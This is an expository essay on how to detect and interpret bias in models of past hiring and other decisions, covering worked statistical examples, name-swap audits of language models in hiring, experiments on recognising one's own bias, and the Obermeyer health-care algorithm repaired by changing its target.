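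Amazon reports on a newer page that candidates whom its matching technology picked out, and who reached an interview, were 24 per cent more likely to get a positive result from their first round than candidates evaluated without it. Amazon's interviewers decide that result, so the software may have found better people, or it may have become better at predicting whom the interviewers would like.

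## How to look for bias in a model of past decisions: a worked example

Others had written formulas for people's judgement before Franglen. In 1923 Henry Wallace, later Vice-President of the United States, proposed in an agricultural article that a weighted sum of this kind could reveal "what is on the corn judge's mind". In the 1950s psychologists began to apply the idea to experts. A researcher shows an expert many cases, each described by the same few numbers, records the expert's verdicts, and then finds the weights that best reproduce them.

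Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) used ratings from 29 clinical psychologists. Each had judged whether 861 psychiatric patients were more likely to be psychotic or neurotic, based on 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses, and then compared both the ratings and the formula's predictions with those diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.31. The formula did slightly better than the psychologist it copied because it rates the same profile the same way every time, whereas people get tired, bored and distracted. Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* reported the same result in almost every study up to 1979. The accepted explanation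 was that a formula captures a judge's underlying policy and leaves out the inconsistency in how the judge applies it. If a recruiter consistently marks women down, that is part of the policy, so the formula will do it too.

These formulas are better at predicting a judge's verdicts than at explaining them. Goldberg thought they probably shouldn't be used to explain how clinicians combine information. Dawes and a colleague tried formulas with random weights, fixing only whether each fact should count for or against. These predicted outcomes about as well as the formulas copied from judges. Quite different weights can produce nearly the same ranking, so an employer's model may reproduce its recruiters' choices well and still be wrong about how much each fact mattered to them.

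Personnel psychologists call their version of the method policy capturing. McCoy (1988), in *The Rating Policies of Corporate and School District Recruiters*, made up 36 data sheets for college seniors with different combinations of grades, work experience and outside activities, and asked recruiters to rate them. About 85 per cent of the recruiters followed the same policy, giving grades a lot of weight and everything else little. Because McCoy invented the applicants, the recruiters could not know anything about them that was missing from her data, whereas an employer that models its old hiring files cannot rule this out.

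### An employer with 10,000 applicants

Amazon has never published the figures that would show what its recruiters did, but an invented employer can show how much such figures would settle. Suppose that 6,000 men and 4,000 women apply to a firm for the same job, and that half of each sex score high on a test. The recruiters then make these decisions:

| Applicants | Number | Hired | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
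| High-scoring men | 3,000 | 1,200 | 40% |
| Low-scoring men | 3,000 | 300 | 10% |
| High-scoring women | 2,000 | 500 | 25% |
| Low-scoring women | 2,000 | 100 | 5% |
| All men | 6,000 | 1,500 | 25% |
| All women | 4,000 | 600 | 15% |

The firm trains a model on these records to predict the recruiters' decision from sex and the test result. If the training procedure is flexible enough, the model's prediction for each applicant is the share of applicants of the same sex and with the same test result whom the recruiters hired. The first four rates in the table are therefore the model's four possible scores.

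Men and women did equally well on the test, so the test explains none of the gap between 25 and 15 per cent. The women's rate is 60 per cent of the men's, well under the four-fifths that American enforcement agencies use as a rough guide. Chance is not a plausible explanation either, because the gap between high-scoring men and women is 15 percentage points, and luck alone would typically shift it by only a little over 1 point in groups of this size. At a firm with only 30 high-scoring men and 20 high-scoring women, luck would typically shift the gap by 13 points, so the same rates would be weak evidence.

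The firm can now repeat what Collier did at St George's and change one fact at a time. If it changes only the recorded sex on a woman's application, a high-scoring woman's score rises from 25 to 40 and a low-scoring woman's rises from 5 to 10. If it does this for all 4,000 women, the number it would expect its recruiters to hire rises from 600 to 1,000.

The type of model affects the estimate of bias. Formulas like Goldberg's give every fact a fixed weight, so one fitted to this firm's records would take 10 points off every woman's score, whatever her test result. That understates the gap among high scorers, which is 15 points, and overstates the gap among low scorers, which is 5.

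Looking at whom the model picks can also mislead the firm. Suppose the firm ranks applicants by score and fills 2,100 places from the top, the same number its recruiters filled. Every place goes to a high-scoring man, because 3,000 men have a score of 40 and no woman has more than 25. The recruiters hired 600 women, but the model that copies them would hire none. It would still hire none if the recruiters had taken 39 per cent of the high-scoring women, just one percentage point below the rate for high-scoring men. In the example that Kleinberg and colleagues give, the firm becomes suspicious when its algorithm mostly picks men. The picks may show which group the recruiters chose less often, but they are a very poor guide to how much less often.

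Removing sex from the predictors makes the pattern disappear. The model then gives every high scorer 34 and every low scorer 8, so men and women have the same average score and the firm sees nothing wrong, even though its recruiters' behavior hasn't changed. The pattern partly comes back if another column is a proxy for sex. Suppose one woman in five lists a women's society on her application and no man does. High scorers who list one then get 25, and the other high scorers get about 35. An employer that wants to examine its recruiters should therefore include sex in the model it uses to do so, even if it would never let a screener use sex.

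A single model also pools the decisions of everyone who did the hiring. Suppose the firm has eight recruiters with equal shares of the applicants. If three of them hired no high-scoring women and the other five treated the sexes alike, the rate for high-scoring women would be five-eighths of 40 per cent, or 25 per cent. Real recruiters do differ this much. Graves and Karren (1996), in *The Employee Selection Interview*, describe their earlier study of 29 recruiters at one large service company, all filling the same kind of job. The recruiters used five criteria in 13 different ways, and the share of applicants they recommended ranged from 6 to 56 per cent. The least effective recruiters used the criteria in a way that contradicted their own ranking of what mattered. The invented firm could fit a separate model to each recruiter, since each would have seen about 250 high-scoring women, but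 most employers have far fewer.

### A portfolio that nobody recorded

All of these figures fit a firm whose recruiters hold women to a higher standard. They also fit one whose recruiters pay no attention to sex. Suppose the applicants can bring a portfolio of past work, which the recruiters look at but nobody enters in the records. Among high scorers, 60 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women have one. The recruiters hire 60 per cent of high scorers who have a portfolio and 10 per cent of those who do not, and they apply these rates equally to both sexes. The overall rates are then:

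men: 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10% = 40%

women: 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10% = 25%

These are the same rates as before. Portfolios can also explain the low scorers' rates. If a fifth of the men and a tenth of the women have portfolios, and the recruiters hire half of those who do and nobody else, they hire 10 per cent of the men and 5 per cent of the women.

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. The model gives weight to sex because sex is the best predictor it has of the missing portfolio. Changing the recorded sex on an application moves the score by 15 points, even though no recruiter would have decided differently. At St George's, the same test was enough to prove that the program discriminated, because the program was making the decisions. The test is weaker evidence of bias in the people whose decisions a program copies.

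If this firm started screening applicants with its model, it would treat men and women unequally, which its recruiters had never done. A high-scoring woman with a portfolio had a 60 per cent chance with the recruiters, but the model gives her 25 per cent because women have portfolios less often. A high-scoring man without a portfolio had a 10 per cent chance with the recruiters, but the model gives him 40 per cent.

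Recruiters who never saw the portfolios could also produce the same rates by favouring men because they believed, correctly, that men were more likely to have one. Economists call this statistical discrimination, and Kleinberg and colleagues note that American law generally forbids it even when the generalisation is accurate. The records alone cannot show whether recruiters did this, disliked working with women, or looked at portfolios and ignored sex.

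### A control that hides the bias

The firm could start recording whether each applicant has a portfolio. If portfolios explain the gap, a model that includes them will give high scorers 60 if they have one and 10 if they don't, and changing the recorded sex won't change either number. But adding columns can also hide real prejudice.

Suppose that instead of reviewing portfolios, the recruiters make a short phone call to each applicant and mark some of them as a "good fit". Men and women do equally well on the phone, but the recruiters give the mark to 60 per cent of high-scoring men and 30 per cent of high-scoring women. They then hire 60 per cent of the high scorers with the mark and 10 per cent of those without it. The arithmetic is the same as in the portfolio example. A model that uses the mark as an input gives no weight to sex, and an auditor who changes an applicant's recorded sex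 sees no change in the prediction, because the recruiters' prejudice is already in the mark.

Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, call this second error included-variable bias. It arises when an analyst controls for a factor that should not affect the decision. The classic case is redlining, in which lenders refused loans in neighbourhoods where minorities lived. An analyst who compares only applicants from the same neighbourhood will find that the lender treated them alike.

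The numbers are the same in both cases, so no statistical analysis of the hiring records can show whether a column is more like the portfolio or the mark for fit. The employer has to know who filled in the column and whether it predicts anything about the work. Jung and colleagues address the second question with a three-step method. The analyst uses all the recorded facts to estimate how well each person would do, compares the groups after controlling only for that estimate, and then checks whether an unrecorded factor could overturn the result. If portfolios predict good work, they will count towards the estimate and account for the gap. If the mark for fit predicts nothing, it will drop out of the estimate and the gap will reappear. The researchers applied their method to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City and found that the traditional tests could mislead.

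The estimate requires performance data, which an employer has only for the people it hired. This lack of data on rejected applicants is also the main difficulty in retraining a model to predict productivity.

### Adding what the hired people produced

Suppose the invented firm does measure output, and measures it the same way for men and women. High scorers of both sexes would produce from 50 to 150 units, spread evenly across that range. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the recruiters can tell in advance what each person would produce. They hire the best 40 per cent of the men, everyone above 110, and these men produce 130 on average. They hire the best 25 per cent of the women, everyone above 125, and these women average 137.5.

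The women whom the firm hired are better than the men because they had to meet a higher standard. In the 1950s, the economist Gary Becker proposed looking for this sign of discrimination, an approach that became known as the outcome test. In his account, a prejudiced manager hires a woman over a man only if she is better by enough to outweigh the manager's distaste. In the invented firm, she has to be better by 15 units. The recruiters turned away 300 high-scoring women between 110 and 125, each of whom would have produced more than the weakest men they hired.

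The outcome test can help show whether the recruiters ignored sex and hired on portfolios. If they did, 90 per cent of the high-scoring men they hired would have portfolios, compared with 72 per cent of the high-scoring women they hired. If portfolios are a sign of good work, and nothing else differs between the sexes, the women should then produce somewhat less than the men. Finding that they produce more would be evidence against this explanation.

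But the test compares the average output of the people hired, while discrimination depends on whether recruiters set a different bar for each group. Suppose that high-scoring women would produce 70 to 170 units and high-scoring men 50 to 150, spread evenly across each range, and that the recruiters hire everyone above 110. The women they hire average 140 and the men 130. The outcome test would suggest that the recruiters were biased against women, even though they held everyone to the same bar. Economists call this problem infra-marginality, because the averages include people well above the bar and not only those at the margin.

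Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, give an example from policing. Some white drivers have a 75 per cent chance of carrying contraband, some black drivers have a 50 per cent chance, and the rest of both groups have a 1 per cent chance. Officers who search anyone with more than a 10 per cent chance, whatever their race, will find contraband in 75 per cent of searches of white drivers and 50 per cent of searches of black drivers. In data on 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina, they found that infra-marginality made the outcome test misleading in practice too. *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022), a study of LinkedIn, makes the same point about hiring with two invented groups of candidates.

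A simple precaution is to look at the hiring rates as well. When women range from 70 to 170 and the bar is 110 for everyone, the firm hires 60 per cent of the high-scoring women and 40 per cent of the men, which does not suggest a higher bar for women. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, prove that a group with both a lower selection rate and better results afterwards must have faced a higher bar, provided that one condition holds. In the hiring example, this means that the share of women among applicants must not rise over some levels of expected output and fall over others.

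The invented firm's figures, 25 per cent and 137.5 for women against 40 per cent and 130 for men, would count as discrimination on this combined test. It is still possible to construct an innocent firm with those figures. Suppose that three-quarters of the high-scoring women would produce between 50 and 110, and the rest between 110 and 165, spread evenly within each range. With a bar of 110 for both sexes, the recruiters hire 25 per cent of the women, and those women average 137.5. The four cases compare as follows:

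| High scorers | Would produce | Bar | Share hired | Average of those hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50–150 | 110 | 40% | 130 |
| Women, higher bar | 50–150 | 125 | 25% | 137.5 |
| Women, higher range | 70–170 | 110 | 60% | 140 |
| Women, uneven spread | 50–165 | 110 | 25% | 137.5 |

The uneven spread breaks Gaebler and Goel's condition, because women are overrepresented at the bottom and again at the very top. The case is contrived, and an employer that believed in it would have to explain why its female applicants were distributed this way. But Simoiu and colleagues think such differences are ordinary in policing, and they construct two situations with identical search and success rates in which a different group faces the lower bar. Gaebler and Goel found that their condition held approximately in data on loans, bar examinations, reoffending and police searches, but they did not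 check it on hiring data.

The invented firm could avoid all this by looking at its weakest recruits. Because it can foresee output, nobody it hired would produce less than the bar, so the lowest output in each group would reveal the bar, 110 for men and 125 for women. Real recruiters cannot foresee output. Some of the people they expect to produce 140 produce 90, and their weakest hires are mostly people they misjudged, so researchers have looked for other ways to find the margin.

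### Lenient and strict recruiters

Some recruiters hire more people than others. If an employer assigns applicants to recruiters at random, a lenient recruiter and a strict one will see similar high-scoring men. The extra men the lenient recruiter hires are near the hiring bar, so the employer can estimate the bar from their output.

Suppose the strict recruiter hires the best 35 per cent of the high-scoring men, who average 132.5, and the lenient one hires the best 45 per cent, who average 127.5. The extra 10 per cent must have averaged

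(45 × 127.5 − 35 × 132.5) ÷ 10 = 110.

Suppose that the strict recruiter hires 20 per cent of the women, averaging 140, and the lenient one 30 per cent, averaging 135. The extra women averaged

(30 × 135 − 20 × 140) ÷ 10 = 125.

The calculation recovers the two bars without anyone observing them. It also finds no bias when recruiters are unbiased. If women ranged from 70 to 170 and each recruiter used the same bar for both sexes (115 for the strict recruiter and 105 for the lenient one), the extra women would average 110, the same as the extra men.

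Gaebler and Goel credit this approach to Arnold and colleagues (2018) and call it statistically compelling. They add that it works only where the assignment is as good as random and the analyst knows who made each decision. The calculation also assumes that the lenient recruiter would hire everyone the strict one would, and some others. But some of Graves and Karren's recruiters went by interpersonal skills and others by work experience alone. When recruiters disagree about who is good, the difference between their two groups of hires no longer consists of people at the margin.

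An employer could instead test its recruiters on invented applicants, as McCoy did, but give each one a man's or a woman's name at random and mix their applications in with real ones. This rules out hidden portfolios, because the employer wrote everything the recruiters see about these applicants. The test requires some deception and covers only the reading of applications.

Interviews are harder to stage. *Determining systematic differences in human graders for machine learning-based automated hiring* (Teodorescu, Ordabayeva and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments, one with American raters and one with Indian raters, who were randomly assigned to judge recorded interviews as text, audio or video. The raters also answered questions about themselves, such as how much they rely on gut feeling and how they view women's rights. The researchers found systematic differences between raters,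 some of which a model could correct for if its training data included the raters' characteristics. The firm that supplied the interviews sells automated interview scoring. Some of its staff co-wrote the paper, and the firm had the chance to review it. For an employer with a model of past decisions, the lesson is to keep a column for who made each decision, which hiring records often lack.

### Swapping names on language models

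An employer that asks a general-purpose language model to read its applicants' résumés has no training table of its own to examine. Researchers can still test the model by changing one fact on a résumé at a time, usually the name, and comparing the scores. Because the résumés are otherwise identical, a difference in scores cannot come from some other difference between applicants, such as a missing portfolio. Studies that compare pass rates for real applicants cannot rule this out. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), for example, compares language models with a working hiring model on real résumés, and the men and women who wrote them may differ in many ways.

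*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) took its method from the large field experiment on American employers by Kline and colleagues. It tested 14 language models, from GPT-3.5 to those current in mid-2026. The race test used 24,024 pairs of applications per model, and the gender test, run on 13 of the models, used 48,048 per model. Only one model favoured white-sounding names, and it also favoured men. Models that leaned towards black-sounding names tended to lean towards women too.

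Several other studies found that language models favour women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, reviews work by Rozado, who tested 22 models on 70 professions and found that nearly all preferred female candidates. The JobFair benchmark ran real, anonymised résumés through ten models, and seven were significantly biased against men in at least one of three industries. The review also mentions one opposite result, and suggests that the direction of the bias may depend on how the researcher frames the task and on gendered wording in the job description.

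The direction of bias can change between two questions about the same person. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), language models rated women as more qualified than men with identical résumés and were up to three times as likely to hire the women. They also recommended lower pay for women, in some cases around 89 cents for every dollar they recommended for a man. An employer that tested only the hiring question would have found only a bias against men.

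Some researchers find that names have little effect. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), an audit of medical advice, describes a study by Vohra and Ravikiran that covered hiring, lending and medical triage. They registered their plan in advance and compared applications that differed only in the name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Switching between rating applicants one at a time and ranking them affected the results about as much as changing the names did. The audit also reports that Tonneau and colleagues ran 14.8 million prompts that signaled group membership in different ways, and that the bias they found changed in size and direction depending on the signal. A first name is only one such signal, so a model that passes a test with names could still react to others.

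An average gap of zero can also hide bias in individual decisions. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) studied nearly a million résumé summaries that four language models wrote for someone else to judge, varying the race and gender that the names suggested. The facts in the summaries stayed much the same, but the evaluative wording shifted with the name, mainly at the extremes and more in open-source models. When another language model made hiring decisions from the summaries, changing the name could help or hurt a candidate, and no one group consistently lost. The researchers warn that ordinary fairness audits might miss this, since most compare group averages.

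These studies used different models, tasks and names, so they can be expected to disagree somewhat. The evidence that many models prefer female candidates when asked whom to hire is fairly strong, because several teams found this preference using different methods. It is much less clear how any particular tool will behave with an employer's own job descriptions and instructions, so the employer would have to test that combination.

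We can learn little about an employer's recruiters from such a test, because a rival firm with quite different staff would get the same result from the same model and prompt. For example, American employers in the experiment by Kline and colleagues called back fewer applicants with distinctively black names, but only one of the 14 language models showed the same bias.

A language model can provide some evidence about a firm's recruiters if the firm has adjusted it on its own hiring records. The firm could run the same name swap before and after the adjustment. Any change in the gap would come from the firm's records, whereas the original gap would not. The firm would still have to check whether those records left out something the recruiters saw, such as a portfolio.

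## Experiments on whether people recognise their own bias in an algorithm

An employer that finds a pattern in its recruiters' decisions and rules out an innocent explanation, such as an unrecorded portfolio, still has to persuade the recruiters that the pattern is there. They may look at the evidence and see nothing wrong, as a senior committee did at St George's. Logg's mirror metaphor assumes that people will recognise themselves in a model of their own decisions. Çeliktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024) tested something close to that assumption in *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, and found that people saw more bias in the decisions of an algorithm trained on their choices than in the choices themselves, even when the two sets of decisions were identical.

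### Rating hosts and drivers

The research consisted of nine experiments with more than 6,000 participants, or roughly 670 in each. Callahan (2024), in *Can the bias in algorithms help us see our own?*, describes the first. Participants read a set of fictional Airbnb listings, each with a star rating and a host's name, and scored how likely they were to rent each one. The researchers had chosen names that were distinctively African American or white. They then told participants about a research finding on how a host's race might bias such scores, showed them a set of scores, and asked them to say, from 1 to 7, how likely it was that bias had influenced it. Each participant saw one of four versions:

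| Label on the scores | Real source of the scores | Bias that participants saw |
|---|---|---|
| Your own | The participant | Less |
| An algorithm's | The participant | More |
| Another person's | The participant | More |
| An algorithm's | An algorithm trained on the participant's scores | More |

The false labels were necessary because an algorithm can be more biased than the person it copies. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago summarises a theory that people favour their own group most when they act automatically, so an algorithm trained on snap choices is more biased in this way than one trained on considered choices. A participant who saw more bias in a real algorithm's scores than in their own might therefore have been right. When the scores labelled as the algorithm's were really the participant's own, only the label could explain the difference.

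The other experiments changed the task and the trait. Morewedge (2024) writes in *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows* that participants also rated ride-hailing drivers on their skill and trustworthiness. They saw relevant details, such as each driver's number of trips, and a photograph that showed the driver's age, sex and attractiveness. The result was the same for every trait, and for participants who belonged to the disadvantaged group, such as women judging bias against women.

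Participants might have noticed their own bias but been unwilling to admit it to a researcher. To test this, the researchers offered a cash bonus to participants whose judgement of the bias matched that of another participant who had seen the same decisions, which gave them a reason to report what an outsider would see. The difference remained, so embarrassment probably does not explain all of it. But because the bonus rewarded agreement rather than accuracy, the experiment cannot show whether people were too easy on themselves or too hard on the algorithm.

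### The bias blind spot

Psychologists call the tendency to notice bias in other people but miss it in oneself the bias blind spot. In one sample of more than 600 US residents, over 85 per cent believed they were less biased than the average American, and only one person believed they were more biased. *Bias in bias recognition* (2020) reports three large studies that found the blind spot across demographic groups. It was strongest among people who firmly believed that biases exist. A recruiter who accepts everything taught in a course on prejudice may therefore still think that it applies mainly to colleagues.

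Çeliktutan and colleagues offer two explanations for their result. One is that people judge themselves and others on different evidence. When people examine their own decisions, they search for conscious thoughts about race or sex, find none and conclude that they chose on merit. They cannot search anyone else's thoughts, so they look at whom that person chose. Morewedge gives the example of an all-male panel of speakers. The organiser may remember never having thought about gender, but the audience sees only the line-up. People cannot see an algorithm's reasoning either, so they judge it by its results too.

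Consistent with this, participants saw as much bias in an algorithm trained on their own decisions as in other participants' decisions or in algorithms trained on those. They saw less bias in their own decisions than in any of these. Those most prone to the blind spot also saw the largest difference in bias between the algorithm and themselves. This correlation is between two similar measures, since both ask people to compare themselves with somebody else.

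The other explanation is self-protection. Participants thought race had influenced the algorithm's ratings more than their own, but they saw no such difference for star ratings and user reviews. If people assumed that an algorithm makes heavy use of every fact it has, they would also have seen more influence from star ratings. Few people mind admitting they prefer a five-star rental. In Advanced Science News' *How the bias in algorithms can help us spot our own* (2024), Morewedge says that people see more of the "things that are more threatening to their self" in algorithms.

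It matters to an employer how much of the effect comes from a lack of evidence and how much from self-protective motives. A lack of evidence does not seem to explain all of it, because participants who judged their own ratings also saw a summary of them, and still saw less bias there than in the algorithm. Morewedge thinks that such summaries help but that self-protective motives remain a barrier. He suggests that people accept the bias in the algorithm partly because they can blame the algorithm for it, even when it learnt from their choices. Logg warned companies against this scapegoating. A recruiter can agree that the model is biased without accepting that their own decisions were.

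Participants also saw more bias in their own ratings when they believed the ratings were another person's, so an employer could, without using an algorithm, ask its recruiters to review anonymous files that include some of their own old decisions. In *Bias in bias recognition*, the gap between self and others faded when participants predicted their own and other people's behaviour at the same time. Asking recruiters to judge their own record and a colleague's side by side would cost almost nothing, though the participants in that study were making predictions, not reviewing real decisions.

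### Correcting the ratings

In the final experiment, participants examined their own ratings, labelled either as their own or as the work of an algorithm trained on their decisions, and could then change them. They were more likely to correct the ratings labelled as the algorithm's, and those ratings ended up less biased than the ones labelled as their own. This partly answers the worry that participants were too hard on the algorithm, because correcting imagined bias would not have made the ratings less biased.

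An employer with real hiring records cannot check as easily whether the bias exists. Callahan reports Morewedge's view that any gender bias in Amazon's model arose "because Amazon's managers were biased in their hiring decisions", and adds that women made up 39 per cent of the company's workforce in 2015. That share does not show whether women who applied were hired at a lower rate than men. If people are quick to see prejudice in an algorithm, they may also see it in a model whose skew has another cause.

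The participants also had less to do than an employer would. The researchers had already told them which bias to look for, and the participants then edited a finished set of ratings. This does not show whether they would judge the next host differently. Similarly, a recruiter might adjust a screener's ranking and go on interviewing as before.

Erasmus University Rotterdam's *PhD defence B. (Begüm) Çeliktutan* (2025), a summary of the first author's thesis, presents the correction result as a novel way to reduce discrimination. Morewedge was more cautious, telling Advanced Science News that the work was at an early stage. He suggested using it in training, where the first step is to get people to see their biases. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) notes that training exercises such as taking another person's perspective have reduced bias in the laboratory, but that there is less evidence that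 they work in real organisations.

### When nobody points out the bias

People renting a room choose for themselves and don't have to explain their choice. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, used a hiring task instead, asking 260 people to pick the best candidates for two jobs with the help of what looked like a hiring algorithm. It scored each applicant, let participants edit the scores, and then made a final selection, to which they could request changes. The scores were racially biased for some participants and unbiased for the others.

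About 60 per cent of the people given biased scores failed to notice the bias, even when the researchers asked about it directly. The experiment tests whether people spot a bias that nobody has described to them beforehand, which is closer to an employer's position than the Airbnb task was. It does not test whether they would recognise their own bias, because the algorithm had not learnt from them.

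Participants with biased scores edited them more than the others did, so some may have sensed that individual scores were wrong without working out the pattern. Participants were more likely to notice the bias if they relied less on the algorithm, and more likely to miss it if they had a more negative attitude towards the group in question. Recruiters with such attitudes are the ones an employer would most want to reach. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach also describe an earlier study by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who found no general tendency to defer to an algorithm, but found that participants were more likely to follow its negative advice about a member of a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

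Showing people a biased model can also make their own decisions worse. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people who worked with a biased algorithm became more biased, and this effect was as large as the gain in accuracy from working with an accurate one. They did not notice this. They rated the accurate algorithm's influence on them a little over half a standard deviation higher than the biased one's, and rated the biased one's influence about the same as that of an algorithm that made random errors.

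People's gender stereotypes also shift in response to suggestions. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* reports an experiment with about 200 people in four groups. All four groups initially chose stereotypical traits for men and women. Each group then received simulated AI suggestions with a different pattern of bias, and the groups' choices diverged in line with those suggestions.

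An employer that wants its recruiters to learn from a model of their past decisions should therefore present it as a record of those decisions, and keep its scores away from the applications they are currently judging. Recruiters who see the scores next to live applications may adopt the biased pattern that the employer hoped they would reject.

### Evidence from working recruiters

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiments of Çeliktutan and colleagues with hiring managers looking at a model of their own hires. The nearest field evidence is in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, which used records from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each of almost 59,000 vacancies, a recruiter first saw a list of candidates recommended by software, and could either examine it or go straight to searching the CV database by hand. Recruiters who examined the list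 before searching then viewed, clicked on and contacted a set of candidates that was fairer by gender than the set chosen by those who skipped it. The combination of software and recruiters was fairer than either alone.

This is encouraging, but the recruiters probably did not see their own bias in the list and correct for it. The software had learnt from how candidates responded to the vacancies recruiters sent them, so its list was not a copy of the recruiters' choices. The search results also hid names, photographs and gender. The recruiters chose which lists to examine, often according to how hard the vacancy looked or which industry it was in, so the difference may come partly from the vacancies.

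Earlier work reviewed in the same study suggests that recruiters do not always act as a safeguard. Dell'Acqua found that experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when helped by a high-quality algorithm, which he put down to "falling asleep at the wheel". In another study, decision-makers chose from lists that an algorithm had balanced by gender. Balancing reduced bias in some professions, but bias persisted in others where the decision-makers had strong preferences.

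Employers can also reward people for finding bias. Li and Fan's *Bias in Algorithm‐Assisted Decision‐Making* reports two experiments on real-world data in which rewarding participants for identifying and correcting biased predictions reduced bias. Unlike changing the label, this does not depend on participants believing that the bias is somebody else's.

A company's model is also usually trained on the decisions of many recruiters, whereas each participant in these experiments saw an algorithm trained only on their own choices. A recruiter can accept that the company's model is biased but assume that the bias came from colleagues, and the bias blind spot makes this reaction likely.

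Recruiters rarely decide what a model should predict. A director who examines the human-resources team's decisions is judging other people, and participants saw bias more readily in others than in themselves. The firm that Kleinberg and colleagues imagine could therefore change its outcome variable without any of its recruiters admitting to prejudice, as long as somebody with the authority to change it was willing to examine their decisions.

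## The health-care algorithm that was repaired by changing its target

The best-documented case of researchers repairing a biased model by changing what it predicts comes from American hospitals. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial program that hospitals used to choose patients for extra help. One of the four researchers was Mullainathan, who also co-wrote the 2004 name experiment and the paper about the imaginary firm whose algorithm mostly picks men, so the case comes from a supporter of the remedy. However, the program's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data and got the same result.

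### What the program predicted

The extra help, known as high-risk care management, gives people with complex illnesses a team of nurses and additional primary-care appointments. It is expensive, so hospitals have to ration it. They would like to find the patients who would benefit most, but benefit is hard to estimate, so they look for the patients with the greatest needs.

The program predicted each patient's total medical costs for the following year from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients who scored at or above the 97th percentile, and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identifies the program as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a division of the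 insurer UnitedHealth Group.

Cost was a reasonable thing to predict. Claims data include it for every patient, sicker people generally cost more, and care management exists partly to save money. Predicting cost was also standard across the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used tools of this kind, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

### Equal costs, unequal illness

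The researchers had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients at a large academic hospital. They compared the number of active chronic conditions in patients who got the same score from the program. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

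The program nevertheless predicted costs accurately. Among patients with the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. An auditor who compared the predictions with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for hospitals and regulators, warns that no basic check will detect a model that is predicting the wrong thing. Someone has to state what the model should predict and then measure that.

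The two results are consistent because American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, and more emergency visits and dialysis. If two patients each have four chronic conditions, and the white patient will cost $10,000 next year and the Black patient $8,200, a model that predicts both figures perfectly will rank the white patient higher. Researchers call this label bias, an error in the outcome variable that disadvantages one group.

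Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of insurance cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients have more trouble with transport, childcare and time off work, and that distrust of doctors and doctors' own prejudice also contribute. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more preventive care.

This makes the case different from a model of past decisions. In *Keeping Algorithms Fair*, an interview with Communications of the ACM, Mullainathan compares a biased algorithm to a Geiger counter, which people should not blame for the radiation it detects. The hospital program did detect something real, but a year's medical costs combine the choices of patients, doctors and insurers, so the skew did not show that any particular person was prejudiced.

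### How many more Black patients would qualify

Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those the program put forward automatically. To estimate what an unbiased program would do, the researchers replaced healthier white patients who had qualified with sicker Black patients who had not, until Black and white patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share to 46.5 per cent.

Newspapers widely repeated this figure, but it comes from a simulation, not a retrained model. The simulation swapped patients based on how ill they turned out to be, whereas a working model has to predict illness from the previous year's data. The researchers' experiment with real models gives a better idea of what a hospital could gain.

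### One set of records and three outcome variables

The researchers trained three new models on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. The first predicted total costs, the second predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. All three used the same training procedure and left out race.

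The table compares the 3 per cent of patients that each model scored highest. The middle columns give these patients' share of all costs and illness.

| Outcome variable | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Chronic conditions | Black share of those picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

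Each model did best on the outcome it was built to predict, but all three did reasonably well on the others, so a hospital could have justified using any of them. Yet the Black share nearly doubled from the first model to the last. Of the terms in the equation from Kleinberg and colleagues' appendix, the researchers changed only *g*, the measure the builder chose.

The patients picked by the third model accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs, against 16.5 per cent for the first, so a hospital that wanted only to find expensive patients would do better with the first. The playbook's claim that retrained models "just work better, for everyone" holds only if the hospital's purpose is to find people who are ill.

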